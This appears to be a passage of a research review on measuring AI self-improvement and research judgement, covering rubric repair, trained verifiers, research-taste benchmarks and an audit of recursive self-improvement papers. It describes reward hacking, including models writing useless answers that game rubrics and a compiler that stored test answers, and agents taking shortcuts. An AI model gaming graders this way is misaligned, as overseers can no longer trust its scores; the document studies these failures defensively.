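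RRI attacks each rubric before it is used for training. One copy of a model sees the rubric and writes the most useless answer that will still score well. Another copy answers the question honestly without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer doesn't outscore the useless one by at least 0.20, the system adds criteria that only the honest answer meets, or penalties that only the useless one incurs. It then attacks the revised rubric, stopping after at most two rounds of repair.

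In one case, a rubric on stroke prevention for an 82-year-old gave full credit to answers that miscalculated the patient's stroke risk and recommended a reduced drug dose without justification. After the repair, the average reward for the trained model's answers to that question fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

As an outside check, Dai and colleagues used HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks with rubrics written by physicians, which they did not use in training. RRI beat training on unrepaired rubrics by 10.9 points with a 9-billion-parameter model and by 12.4 points with a 27-billion-parameter one. Models still graded the answers against the physicians' rubrics, but the ranking stayed the same when Dai and colleagues switched to the benchmark's official judge. The larger model also improved on legal, financial and scientific tasks that it had not trained on.

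A version that revised its tasks and rubrics from training feedback, without any attacks, gained 8.2 of the 10.9 points, so the adversary contributed less than the name suggests. The improvement also varied widely by task. The smaller model gained 39 points on writing tasks such as referral letters but only half a point each on consultation and research tasks.

After the first patch, the adversary still found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. Dai and colleagues also examined 12,147 training cases in which a rubric had preferred the worse of two answers. In a third of them, the rubric had no penalty for the false or unsafe content. In 14%, the rubric's own answer was wrong, outdated or only one of several defensible ones. An attack can't reliably expose this second kind of fault, because the honest answer comes from the same model and may contain the same mistake.

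Static rubrics can even do harm. In a role-play experiment in *EvoRS* (2026), training with static rubrics lowered a model's score from 64.5 to 62.0, while a reward system that revised itself during training raised it to 66.4. The revising system never saw the categories used to audit it, although the final judges were again models. *EvoRubrics* (2026) argues that competition between a model and its rubric writer can supply a learning signal without external supervision. That may be true, but an outside check is still needed to find out whether training on that signal improves the model. When Dai and colleagues tested their own implementation of EvoRubrics on the physicians' rubrics, it scored 0.493, against 0.424 for unrepaired rubrics and 0.533 for RRI.

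### Verifiers that learn from the answer key

A model that can't find the error in its own solution can often find it when also shown a correct solution. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses this to train a verifier. One copy of the model reads a flawed attempt alongside the reference solution and writes feedback. A second copy sees only the attempt and learns to produce the same feedback. The second copy can then criticise attempts at new problems without a reference solution.

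They tested it in a loop where a generator revises its solution until the verifier accepts it or the rounds run out. An untrained verifier's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stayed flat, much as in Zhou's self-training experiment. At the same acceptance rate, the solutions accepted by the trained verifier were correct three to five times as often as those accepted by the untrained one. On science problems that an 8-billion-parameter model had failed in every preliminary attempt, the loop solved 2.1% with the untrained verifier and 21.0% with the trained one. A model about 30 times larger solved 8.0% without a verifier.

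Answer keys provide the outside check here, both in training the verifier and in measuring the result. They also account for much of the gain when the generator itself trains inside the loop. In one comparison, this training raised accuracy on first attempts from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier, and to 29.8% when the generator criticised itself. In both cases, the generator was rewarded when its final answer matched the key. The trained verifier made a larger difference after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% without it.

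Wu and Raghunathan leave open whether the method extends to code or open-ended reasoning. Research poses a harder problem, because unsolved problems have no reference solutions. A verifier would have to learn on solved problems and apply the same skill to unsolved ones.

### What checks the new evaluator?

Each of these systems improves an evaluator by consulting another source of judgement, which can also be wrong. For example, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking as the gap between the judge used in training and a stronger judge from another model family, but acknowledges that the stronger judge "is not ground truth". A third judge could check the second, but it could share the same bias, so the checking has to end at a reference that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

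The choice of reference matters more as research on evaluators grows. Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers and found 318 whose main subject is evaluators, 82% of which date from 2026.

Three kinds of reference are realistic candidates:

| Reference | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Executable tests | Cheap to repeat, but expensive to write for large programs | They miss part of the job, or agents learn to satisfy them without doing it |
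| Expert labels | Slow, with a new cost for every item | Experts make mistakes, disagree, or can't judge work beyond their own |
| Later real-world outcomes | Months or years of waiting | Other causes affect the result, and the loop has moved on before it arrives |

Executable tests are the obvious choice where they exist, and proof checkers are the strictest kind. Their weakness is that what a program can check may differ from what someone wants, as with the compiler that stored its test answers.

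*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a method that repeatedly revises a rubric wherever its scores differ from human scores. Even a minimal first draft eventually matched human-written rubrics, which suggests that a good outside check matters more than a good starting point. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents another rubric generator, recommends that experts always review the output and warns that its rubrics may stop separating good answers from bad ones as models improve.

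But errors in the anchor's labels also limit how much selection can improve an evaluator. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong. An evaluator that judges every item correctly scores 90%, and a slightly less accurate one that has learned some of the labellers' mistakes scores higher. Beyond that point, selection on the anchor makes evaluators worse.

Outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion of the work. If a training method still helps at a hundred times the scale, it doesn't matter whether reviewers liked the idea. But outcomes are too slow and too few to steer a loop that makes dozens of decisions a day, so they are probably best used to check the experts or the tests from time to time. Even then, they cover only the ideas that someone chose to pursue. If a judge wrongly rejects a good proposal, there is no outcome to learn from.

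A useful reference also takes more work to build as evaluators improve. The held-out test for paper reviewers in the Red Queen experiments had 100 papers, which gives a reviewer's accuracy a standard error of about 4 points. A test this size can tell a good reviewer from a poor one but can't choose between two good ones. Each time the difference between the candidates halves, the number of labels needed roughly quadruples, and the labels also have to be more accurate.

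## Tests of AI research judgement

The evaluators in those experiments judged finished work. Researchers also have to use judgement earlier, when they pick a problem and decide which experiment to run next. Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *TastyBench*, distinguish strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. The best model now beats experts on one test of tactical taste, but models mostly do worse than people on tests of strategic taste. The two kinds of test also define a right answer differently, which may explain part of the gap.

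### Designing experiments for a fixed goal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the tactical part with eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data, pre-training a language model and modelling people's preferences. The tasks are secret so that solutions don't leak into the training of future models.

Two agents split the work so that judgement can be tested separately from programming skill. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words and reads the report, but never writes the code. A fixed coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiment on a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor. The Researcher sees its score on validation data, but a hidden test set determines the final result. A run ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first.

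Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. After 4 to 16 hours of paid reading on the subject, at least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and budgets. The best human attempt at each task became the expert baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = H_expert(s) / H_model(s)

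Here H(s) is the number of processor hours a run needed to reach score s, and s is the final score of whichever run did worse. That run counts as having used its whole budget. If an expert ends at some score after 40 hours and a model passes that score after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07, because the expert baseline needed 7% of the budget, or about three hours, to match o1's final result.

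Among 20 models, each run six times per task, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Claude Fable 5.1 came next at about 1.7, but its interval includes 1, so it may be no better than the experts.

The baseline is demanding because it compares a model's average run with the best of two or more human attempts. Opus 5.5 was also far cheaper, at $282 a run against $9,123 for the experts. But there are only eight tasks (seven for Opus 5.5, which refused one), and multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between them, so another eight tasks could give a noticeably different figure. The measure also doesn't account for how much a model thinks between experiments. A version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking while its experiments ran was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no gain.

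### Efficiency and final results

Between 2023 and December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the final scores, ignoring how much of the budget each run had needed. By that measure, the models' performance relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. If both trends continued for a year, efficiency would rise sixteenfold and final performance about 1.8-fold.

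These figures are compatible because research on a fixed problem has diminishing returns. Suppose an expert gets 90% of the way to a final score in 10 hours and needs another 30 hours for the rest. A model that reaches 90% after 40 hours has a multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25. A later model that matches the expert's final score in the same time has a multiplier of 1. Its result is only 11% better, but its multiplier is four times as high. Near the expert's final score, where the expert's progress is slowest, small gains in quality can produce large gains in measured efficiency. This may partly explain why the two trends separated.

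Both measures are valid. A laboratory short of processors cares how soon it reaches a given result, which is why Jaffe and Sherburn use the multiplier to adjust forecasts of AI progress. However, someone who hears that research taste doubles every three months will probably imagine much better research, but the final scores have improved far more slowly than that.

### When nobody supplies the metric

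One objection is that this kind of test measures skill at optimising a number that someone else chose. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, call AI research a "much cleaner field" than the study of politics, for which they built their own test. Jaffe and Sherburn concede much of the objection. Every task in TasteVal has a fast and fairly noiseless score, and none requires the model to choose a problem. They attribute progress so far mainly to tuning settings and moderately difficult adaptation of known methods, and warn that progress may slow if further gains require new ideas.

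To test how much the supplied score matters, they also withheld the metric and the validation data on four tasks, and told the model only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts used for comparison did have the metric, so 0.54 probably understates how Opus 5.0 would do against people in the same position. Still, both multipliers fell by about half, which suggests that the models' performance depends a good deal on the supplied score.

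Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often assembled them from public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part often predicted scores on the hidden data poorly. A loop without a given metric therefore depends on its agent's skill at making a quality signal, and the newer model seems to have been better at this here.

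To see whether any of the research was original, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 classify 540 final submissions. Most of the better ones combined published methods, and some changed a method's structure. None contained a component that was new to the literature. Neither did the human submissions, of which 20% tuned an existing recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one. A single processor and 40 hours may leave little room for invention, so this result may reflect the tasks more than a difference between models and people.

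The experts handled noise better than Fable 5.1. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, while people usually made one change at a time. A loop run by such a model is more likely to keep changes that improved the score only by chance.

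In a separate experiment that measured judgement without any optimisation, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs, given each experiment's description and the run's history. Always guessing the previous score would give an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and noise makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models have closed about half of that gap. Their error has fallen steadily since GPT-4 Turbo, by about 0.05 a year. This is far slower than a doubling every three months, but the two rates can't be compared directly because predicting a score is only one part of choosing experiments.

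### Distance from a perfect score

Another benchmark scored by outcomes gives a less flattering impression. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, present 45 tasks from the data and evaluation company Scale, written with about 60 AI researchers and covering ten areas of AI development. Here the model does everything itself. It chooses experiments, writes the code, interprets the results and decides when to stop, with at most 12 hours on H100 processors. A hidden test then measures how much of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect score it has closed:

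share of gap closed = (final score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent solves 74%, the agent has closed 63 of the 89 percentage points between the baseline and a perfect score, or 71% of the gap. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7% of the gap on average, the most of the 13 models tested, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On pre-training tasks, no model closed more than 6.2% on average.

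Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. They may well be right, but these scores don't establish it, because there is no human baseline. Opus 5.5, which beat the experts on TasteVal, closed about a quarter of the gap here, and a human expert given the same 12 hours might close more or less.

Some perfect scores are also unattainable. Yi and Gosai mention zero loss as one possible target, but no language model can predict real text without error. If a pre-training task used that target, an agent that cut the loss from 3.0 to 2.8 would close only 7% of the gap to zero, though researchers might consider it an excellent result. So the low pre-training scores may partly reflect the scoring scale.

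The agents' observed behaviour bears more directly on judgement. They stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and took shortcuts. A better programmer with the same habits would still do poor research. The scores are also rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 24.9%.

### Choosing between proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether a model can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. It uses the opinions of other researchers as the right answers, because no hidden test can score a proposal that nobody has carried out.

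Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues found that researchers' initial scores agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, little better than chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% among judgements made with strong confidence. The benchmark keeps only confident judgements in which the two scores differ by at least 2 points, leaving 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with the label on these pairs an estimated 77% of the time.

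Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60% of the labels, more than any other model. Nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Baig and colleagues note that the margin of error for each model is about 10 points, so the benchmark can't rank the models reliably. Fable 5 did improve when it reasoned for longer, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort.

A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers could discuss and revise their judgements while the models could not, and that human agreement was better than chance only after this discussion and revision. The reply conceded both points, so 77% is a high standard for a model working alone. But the researchers who checked a label had not discussed it with the person who gave it, so persuasion alone can't explain their agreement. People can evidently recognise something in the pairs that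 most models miss.

Some of the models' errors come from not following instructions. The instructions tell the models not to focus on how well a proposal answers the question that prompted it, but they focus on this anyway when both proposals answer the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same set-up, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, far worse than guessing. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 points. Many models also changed their preferences when the proposals appeared in the opposite order. Developers may be able to fix both faults without improving the models' research judgement much.

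As with the Red Queen system's anchor, errors in the labels limit what even a perfect judge can score. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers each pick it with probability q, making their mistakes independently. They agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 77% then means that each researcher is right about 87% of the time. The limit is therefore 87%, and a model that scored 60% would be right about 64% of the time. These figures are too high if the researchers share mistakes, as members of one small field may well do.

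Some disagreements have no right answer. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, and 23% because researchers had different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalise. Rereading settles the first kind, and an experiment could settle the second. But 21% arose because researchers gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty, which no experiment would settle. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of earlier preferences, the models often just identified which techniques a particular researcher liked. A loop trained on such labels could score very well just by learning the preferences of ten people.

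### Choosing what to study

In a test called SnyderBench, Hall and Myers scored the question in a research proposal separately from the plan for answering it. They asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose causal studies of American politics, and gave them summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder as examples of good work. Human and AI graders then compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which study would teach more about something important if nobody knew the answer yet. The human graders were doctoral candidates who didn't know Snyder's work well.

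The designs improved abruptly. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's in only 9% of comparisons, because early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. From January 2026, nearly all the new frontier models won more often than they lost. They had begun to look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule decides who is affected. GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of the time, according to 杨 (2026), *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews.

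The questions improved much less. According to 杨, no OpenAI model and no model released before 2026 won half of its comparisons on questions. Only Fable 5.1 clearly did better than Snyder. With 19 models in the test, one might stand out partly by luck.

The choice of baseline probably exaggerates this contrast. Snyder's most cited papers represent the questions from a long career that mattered most to other researchers, so their questions are hard to beat. Their designs are easier to beat because many of the papers appeared decades ago, and models can draw on research methods that have become common since. Nobody has carried out the winning designs, and a convincing natural experiment may turn out to have no usable data.

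The human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question in their field is a meaningful target, or whether people value a question partly because a person thought of it. But most of the models scored below 50%, and random verdicts would have put about half of them above it, so at least some of the graders, human or AI, must share a preference for Snyder's questions. The results don't show whether that preference is a good guide to valuable research.

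### Agreement with later research

To avoid relying on graders' preferences, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' research proposals with later papers. Agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025. The study measured how closely the proposals matched the papers that appeared in those areas between January and August 2026.

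A language model summarises each proposal and paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model decides whether a proposal matches a paper under each heading. Rarer matches count for more, with a weight of

w = −log₂ p

where p is the share of human papers that match another human paper under that heading. In machine learning systems, for example, p is 28% for problems and 4% for approaches, so a matching approach counts about two and a half times as much as a matching problem.

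Human papers score only 11% to 14% against one another by this measure, because two papers rarely present the same idea. The proposals reached 18% of that human level, and 26% of it for the literature they cited. When Zhong and colleagues had two of the models write up to 17 times as many proposals, the match improved little and levelled off well below the human level.

They conclude that models can find the directions a field is working on but seldom arrive at its concrete approaches. For instance, one 2026 paper speeds up models made of many specialised parts by training them to reuse recently used parts. One AI-generated proposal identified the same problem but suggested predicting which parts would be needed next, without changing the model.

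IdeaTaste gives only weak evidence that methods are the models' particular weakness, which would be the reverse of SnyderBench, where models were good at methods and poor at questions. A different approach needn't be a worse one, and the proposal in this example might work. Matching an approach is also hard for people, as the 4% figure indicates. Relative to that human level, Meta's Llama 4 Scout did about equally badly on problems, approaches and plans.

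Reviewers' ratings give a stronger reason to doubt the matching score. Eleven experienced reviewers rated 96 of the proposals and 96 of the human papers without knowing their source. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, had matched the most human ideas, but its proposals got the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. Proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had matched very few, got the highest rating of any model's, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. A loop that chose a model by its matching score would have picked the one reviewers rated lowest. Perhaps vague proposals overlap with more papers, though Zhong and colleagues don't test this.

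The reviewers gave AI proposals 50 points for expected success and human papers 71, while the two were much closer on presentation (58 and 63). This is probably the study's most informative result, but it has two weaknesses. First, reviewers identified 86% of the AI proposals as written by AI, so the review was hardly blind, though they also mistook 39% of the human papers for AI work. Second, the human papers describe projects that went well enough to be published, whereas nobody had removed the AI ideas that would fail.

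Zhong and colleagues also asked whether the AI proposals that matched no human paper were opportunities that researchers had overlooked. They think not, because these proposals scored 8 points lower on expected success than the AI proposals that matched a paper. But the overall ratings differed by only 1 point, which is little evidence either way. None of the six models was among the strongest available in late 2026, so the scores may understate what current systems can do.

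### When someone carries out the ideas

Both SnyderBench and the expert review in IdeaTaste assess only research proposals. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had people carry out the proposed research. An earlier study by the same three researchers had found that experts rated ideas from an AI agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from human researchers. The agent's ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models.

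For the second study, 43 researchers each took a randomly assigned idea, 19 from people and 24 from the AI. They spent an average of 103 hours on it and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores out of 10, before and after the work:

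| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but their scores then fell significantly more on each one and ended slightly lower. With 43 projects, that final difference could be chance. The study therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but it doesn't show that the AI ideas were worse.

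The reviewers' comments help to explain the fall. When they read proposals, they often assumed that the method would work, and said that the paper would be exciting if it did. Once they saw results, they noticed weak baselines, missing analyses and high running costs. Some AI proposals were also too ambitious to carry out in full. Six of them called for people to evaluate the outputs, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

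Si and colleagues also found that scores from before and after the ideas were carried out were only weakly correlated in most cases. For the AI ideas, the correlation on excitement was moderately negative. Expert opinion of a proposal was therefore a poor signal in general, and it was also biased in favour of AI ideas. A loop that selected the AI proposals rated most exciting would have done no better than random selection, and perhaps worse.

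Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now very old. Reviewers may also have learned to be more sceptical, since those in IdeaTaste expected AI proposals to succeed less often than human ones. But the result is a good reason to discount the 93% win rate in SnyderBench until someone runs the designs, because good writing and a sophisticated plan can impress a grader whether or not the study would work.

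### Outcomes, opinions and publication records

TasteVal and RSI Bench can score a decision by its outcome, because the goal is fixed and a result arrives within days. This makes their scores much harder to dispute, but only as measures of how well a decision served that goal. Scoring the choice of a goal requires knowing what else the researcher could have worked on and how valuable that work would have been. No experiment reveals this quickly, so the other tests use opinions or publications instead.

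Publications record what researchers chose to pursue, which depends on fashion and funding as well as merit. An excellent idea that nobody pursued in 2026 gets no credit in IdeaTaste. Citations have similar faults. Mahajan and colleagues scored taste by how quickly papers gathered citations, which they themselves call a flawed metric. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) takes its right answers from an index with seven components, computed from publication databases with the same weights for mathematics, medicine and finance. Models generally did better when they had tools that look up such data. The tools may have helped them judge the papers, or may have given them some of the data used to compute the answers.

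Imperfect references make good judges look worse than they are, so the scoring must explain some of the difference between the two kinds of test, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. People agreed on 77% of the pairs in *TASTE*, so its labels contain real information about how researchers judge, and most models failed to use it. A real difference in skill would also be unsurprising, because developers can train models far more easily on tasks with measurable outcomes than on choosing goals.

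A version of the experiment by Si and colleagues with current models could separate these explanations. It would now take much less human work, since a coding agent like the one in TasteVal could do most of the 103 hours of work that each idea required. People and models would each choose problems as well as methods, and the agent would carry out both sets of ideas under the same budget to show which ones worked. Experts would still have to judge whether the successful ideas were worth pursuing, but they could base their judgement on results rather than proposals.

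## Audits of published studies: does the system get better at improving?

Those tests compare AI models with people, so they don't show whether a research loop gets better at improving itself, as recursive self-improvement requires. Many papers now claim that their loops do this. Chen, Zhu and Zheng surveyed the published studies to find out how many included an experiment that could show it.

### How the survey worked

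The audit covered papers posted to the preprint server arXiv up to 17 October 2026 with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. Of the 173 papers found, 106 had appeared since 1 September. It included studies that built and ran a loop, evaluated the result and claimed an improvement, even if the loop had mostly failed. Of the 114 studies that qualified, 90 call their own system recursive self-improvement and the other 24 mention it only as motivation.

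For each study, Chen, Zhu and Zheng recorded 30 items, such as what the loop changes, which tasks produced the headline score and how many times the authors ran the whole loop. An AI assistant read every paper in full and proposed a code for each item. A person then coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the assistant's answers. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 codes. A third reader settled the disagreements without knowing who had given which answer, siding with the person 174 times and the assistant 3 times.

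The assistant was therefore wrong on about a fifth of the codes, and perhaps slightly more, since the third reader never looked at codes on which both coders agreed. In the sample, it overcounted studies that tested on tasks unused for any selection (66%, against a settled 41%) and undercounted those with null controls, such as runs with shuffled feedback (7%, against a settled 28%). Chen, Zhu and Zheng clarified their rules and recoded the affected items in every study, again with AI assistance. Outside the sample, people checked only the codes for comparisons between improvers.

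### What the 90 studies report

| Evidence | Studies that report it |
|---|---|
| Any evaluation beyond the development tasks | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Evaluation on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| A baseline with the same budget as the loop | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| Two or more audited reruns of the full loop | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| A null control | 17 of 90 (19%) |
| Audits across rounds, among studies claiming that gains accumulate | 27 of 45 (60%) |
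| A swap test with matched budgets, among studies claiming a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

The 60% figure is probably too high. The human-checked sample includes 22 of these studies, and only 45% of the 22 tested on tasks that had not been used for selection. With so few studies, the 45% has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, but it comes from better coding. Reruns were also rare in the human-checked sample, at 14%. The swap-test count does not depend on the AI assistant's judgement of the experiments, because a person independently coded all of those comparisons.

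Of the 90 studies, 66 report a single run or don't give the number of runs, perhaps because reruns take a lot of compute when each one trains models or runs thousands of agent attempts. Readers of these studies can't tell whether a method usually works or only worked once.

The graders are often weak too. In 34 studies, a model's judgment helps decide which changes the loop keeps. Fourteen let the system change its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and eight of those have no fixed outside reference. Of the 25 studies with open-ended work, only one relied on human raters alone for its audit.

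The same gaps appear beyond papers that use the popular label. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also coded 20 established works that Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose as representative in a survey of the same field. Nine of the 20 tested on tasks that had not been used for selection, and five audited reruns. Eight claimed to produce a better improver, and one of those eight ran a swap test with matched budgets.

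### Why one run cannot isolate the improver

Gains from different rounds of a single run are hard to compare because the system changes between rounds and may become easier or harder to improve. If the tenth round gains more than the second, the improver may have got better, or the system may have become easier to improve.

Let g(s, I) be the expected audited gain when improver I works on system s with a fixed budget. A run shows the early improver I₁ on the early system s₁, and the later improver I₂ on the later system s₂. The difference between their gains has two parts:

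g(s₂, I₂) − g(s₁, I₁) = [g(s₂, I₂) − g(s₂, I₁)] + [g(s₂, I₁) − g(s₁, I₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the improver, and the second is the effect of changing the system. Both contain g(s₂, I₁), the gain from applying the early improver to the later system, which the run never measures.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver at all gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B:

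| | Working on A | Working on B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 0.1 (observed) | 0.8 |
| Later improver | 0.1 | 0.8 (observed) |

A run that passes from A to B shows the gain growing eightfold, though the improvers are equally good. Comparing only systems with equal scores does not correct this, since A and B have the same score. More runs don't correct it either if the state of the system determines its improver, because each system then always appears with the same improver. Filling in the missing cells requires a swap test, which gives both improvers the same starting system and the same budget.

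The runs being compared must start out identical except for the improver. Chen, Zhu and Zheng rejected two comparisons for failing this requirement, though both coders had accepted them. In one, from a system called SwarmRSI, the experienced improver carried parts of earlier solutions into the new tasks.

### The swap tests so far

The oldest of the four accepted tests comes from Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. An improver in STOP is a short program that takes some code and a way to score it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the best one. STOP then runs the improver on its own code. The score for a candidate improver I is its average success on n other tasks:

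û(I) = (1/n) · Σ u(I(u, s))

Here s is a task's starting code, u is the function that scores it, and I(u, s) is the code the improver returns. The language model itself never changes. GPT-4 rewrote the simple first improver to use methods such as beam search, genetic algorithms and simulated annealing.

The development task was learning parity with noise, in which a program sees examples, some with wrong labels, and must then predict labels that depend on an unknown subset of the bits in a string. In five separate runs, Zelikman and colleagues tested the improver from each round on 50 fresh instances, always from the same starting code. Over one to three rounds of self-improvement, the average score rose with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral.

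One of the GPT-4 improvers also beat the first improver on five new problems. Its advantage ranged from 1.5 points on a version of the quadratic assignment problem to 54 points on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. These problems played no part in choosing the improver, so the results are good evidence that it had become better at optimising short algorithms. But Zelikman and colleagues caution that an improver that is better on such tasks may not be better at improving itself, which the transfer test did not measure.

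In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger system. MetaRSI can generate training data, edit the harness or train the model's weights. A scheduler chooses which to do next and can rewrite the instructions for proposing each kind of change. After a complete round of improvement, another agent revises the scheduler's instructions. A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters plays all these roles and is also the model that the system improves.

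The first round raised the model's average by 10.9 points on sealed test sets from four benchmarks of programming, science and mathematics. Tan and colleagues then made two copies of the resulting system and used the original improver on one and the updated improver on the other, with the same budget. Over five runs, the original improver added an average of 4.9 points and the updated one 7.2. The updated improver was ahead on all four benchmarks, by 1.6 to 3.3 points. The largest difference amounts to at most two of the 60 problems in the mathematics set, but luck is a less likely explanation because all four results favor the updated improver.

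These figures also show that a single run can be misleading. The gain fell from 10.9 points in the first round to 7.2 in the second, which would have suggested that the improver was getting worse. In the swap test, the first-round improver gained 4.9 points on the second-round system. The fall of 3.7 points therefore combines a 2.3-point increase from changing the improver with a 6.0-point decrease from working on a system whose easiest gains had already been made.

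MetaRSI ran both improvers for five rounds. The updated path gained 26.2 points in total and the original 20.7, but by the fifth round their gains had shrunk to 1.4 and 0.7 points. Tan and colleagues ran only one swap test, and showing that improvement compounds would take a series of them in which the later improver's advantage grows. After the second round, the two paths were also working on different systems. The agent that updates the improver never changes. Its updates used a separate budget, so the test shows that the updated improver was better but not that the update was worth the resources it took.

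This test comes closest of all to testing research judgement, because the scheduler makes tactical research choices when it decides whether to collect data, edit code or run training. Over the five rounds, the updated scheduler's choice of sequence lost 8.2% of the attainable gain, compared with 16.5% for the original. However, the benchmarks still set the goal. The paper argues in its abstract that self-improvement must move into fields where argument, replication or measurement determines what is correct, but all its experiments use tests or answer keys.

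The later improver also did better in the two remaining tests. In Sivia, a system that learns to draw, the learned procedure for updating skills beat the initial procedure when both started from the same skill. The fourth test, in MASS, was a model-graded comparison of workflow plans.

AIDE² reports the best-designed test with an unclear result. Srikanth and colleagues call it an ignition test, because they expect self-improvement to accelerate only if a discovered agent runs the loop better than the agent that discovered it. AIDE-human had discovered AIDE₄₇ by running the outer loop. In the test, each agent ran the outer loop three times for 50 steps, starting each run by rewriting AIDE₄₇'s code. The final grades averaged 0.780 when AIDE₄₇ ran the loop and 0.782 when AIDE-human did.

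AIDE₄₇ came near its final grade after about 20 steps and AIDE-human after about 40, which may mean that AIDE₄₇ improves agents faster. But each had only three runs, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. Final grades may also be a poor basis for comparison, because the selection tasks may leave little room above 0.778, where the main run ended. A better improver could therefore finish no higher than a worse one. The grade also guided the loop, and testing all six final agents on outside benchmarks would have cost too much.

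AIDE² does not claim a better improver, so the survey does not count it among the 26 studies that do. Of those 26, 23 report some comparison involving the improver, and the proposed method came out ahead in 22. The exception was STOP, which had a mixed result. These results are not good evidence that improvers usually get better, because researchers whose comparison fails have less reason to claim a better improver, and their studies therefore tend to be left out of the count.

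Wu, Xu and colleagues conclude in their survey that systems can improve how they produce updates in limited settings, but that nobody has shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates. The swap tests support both conclusions.

### Evolving and frozen improvers

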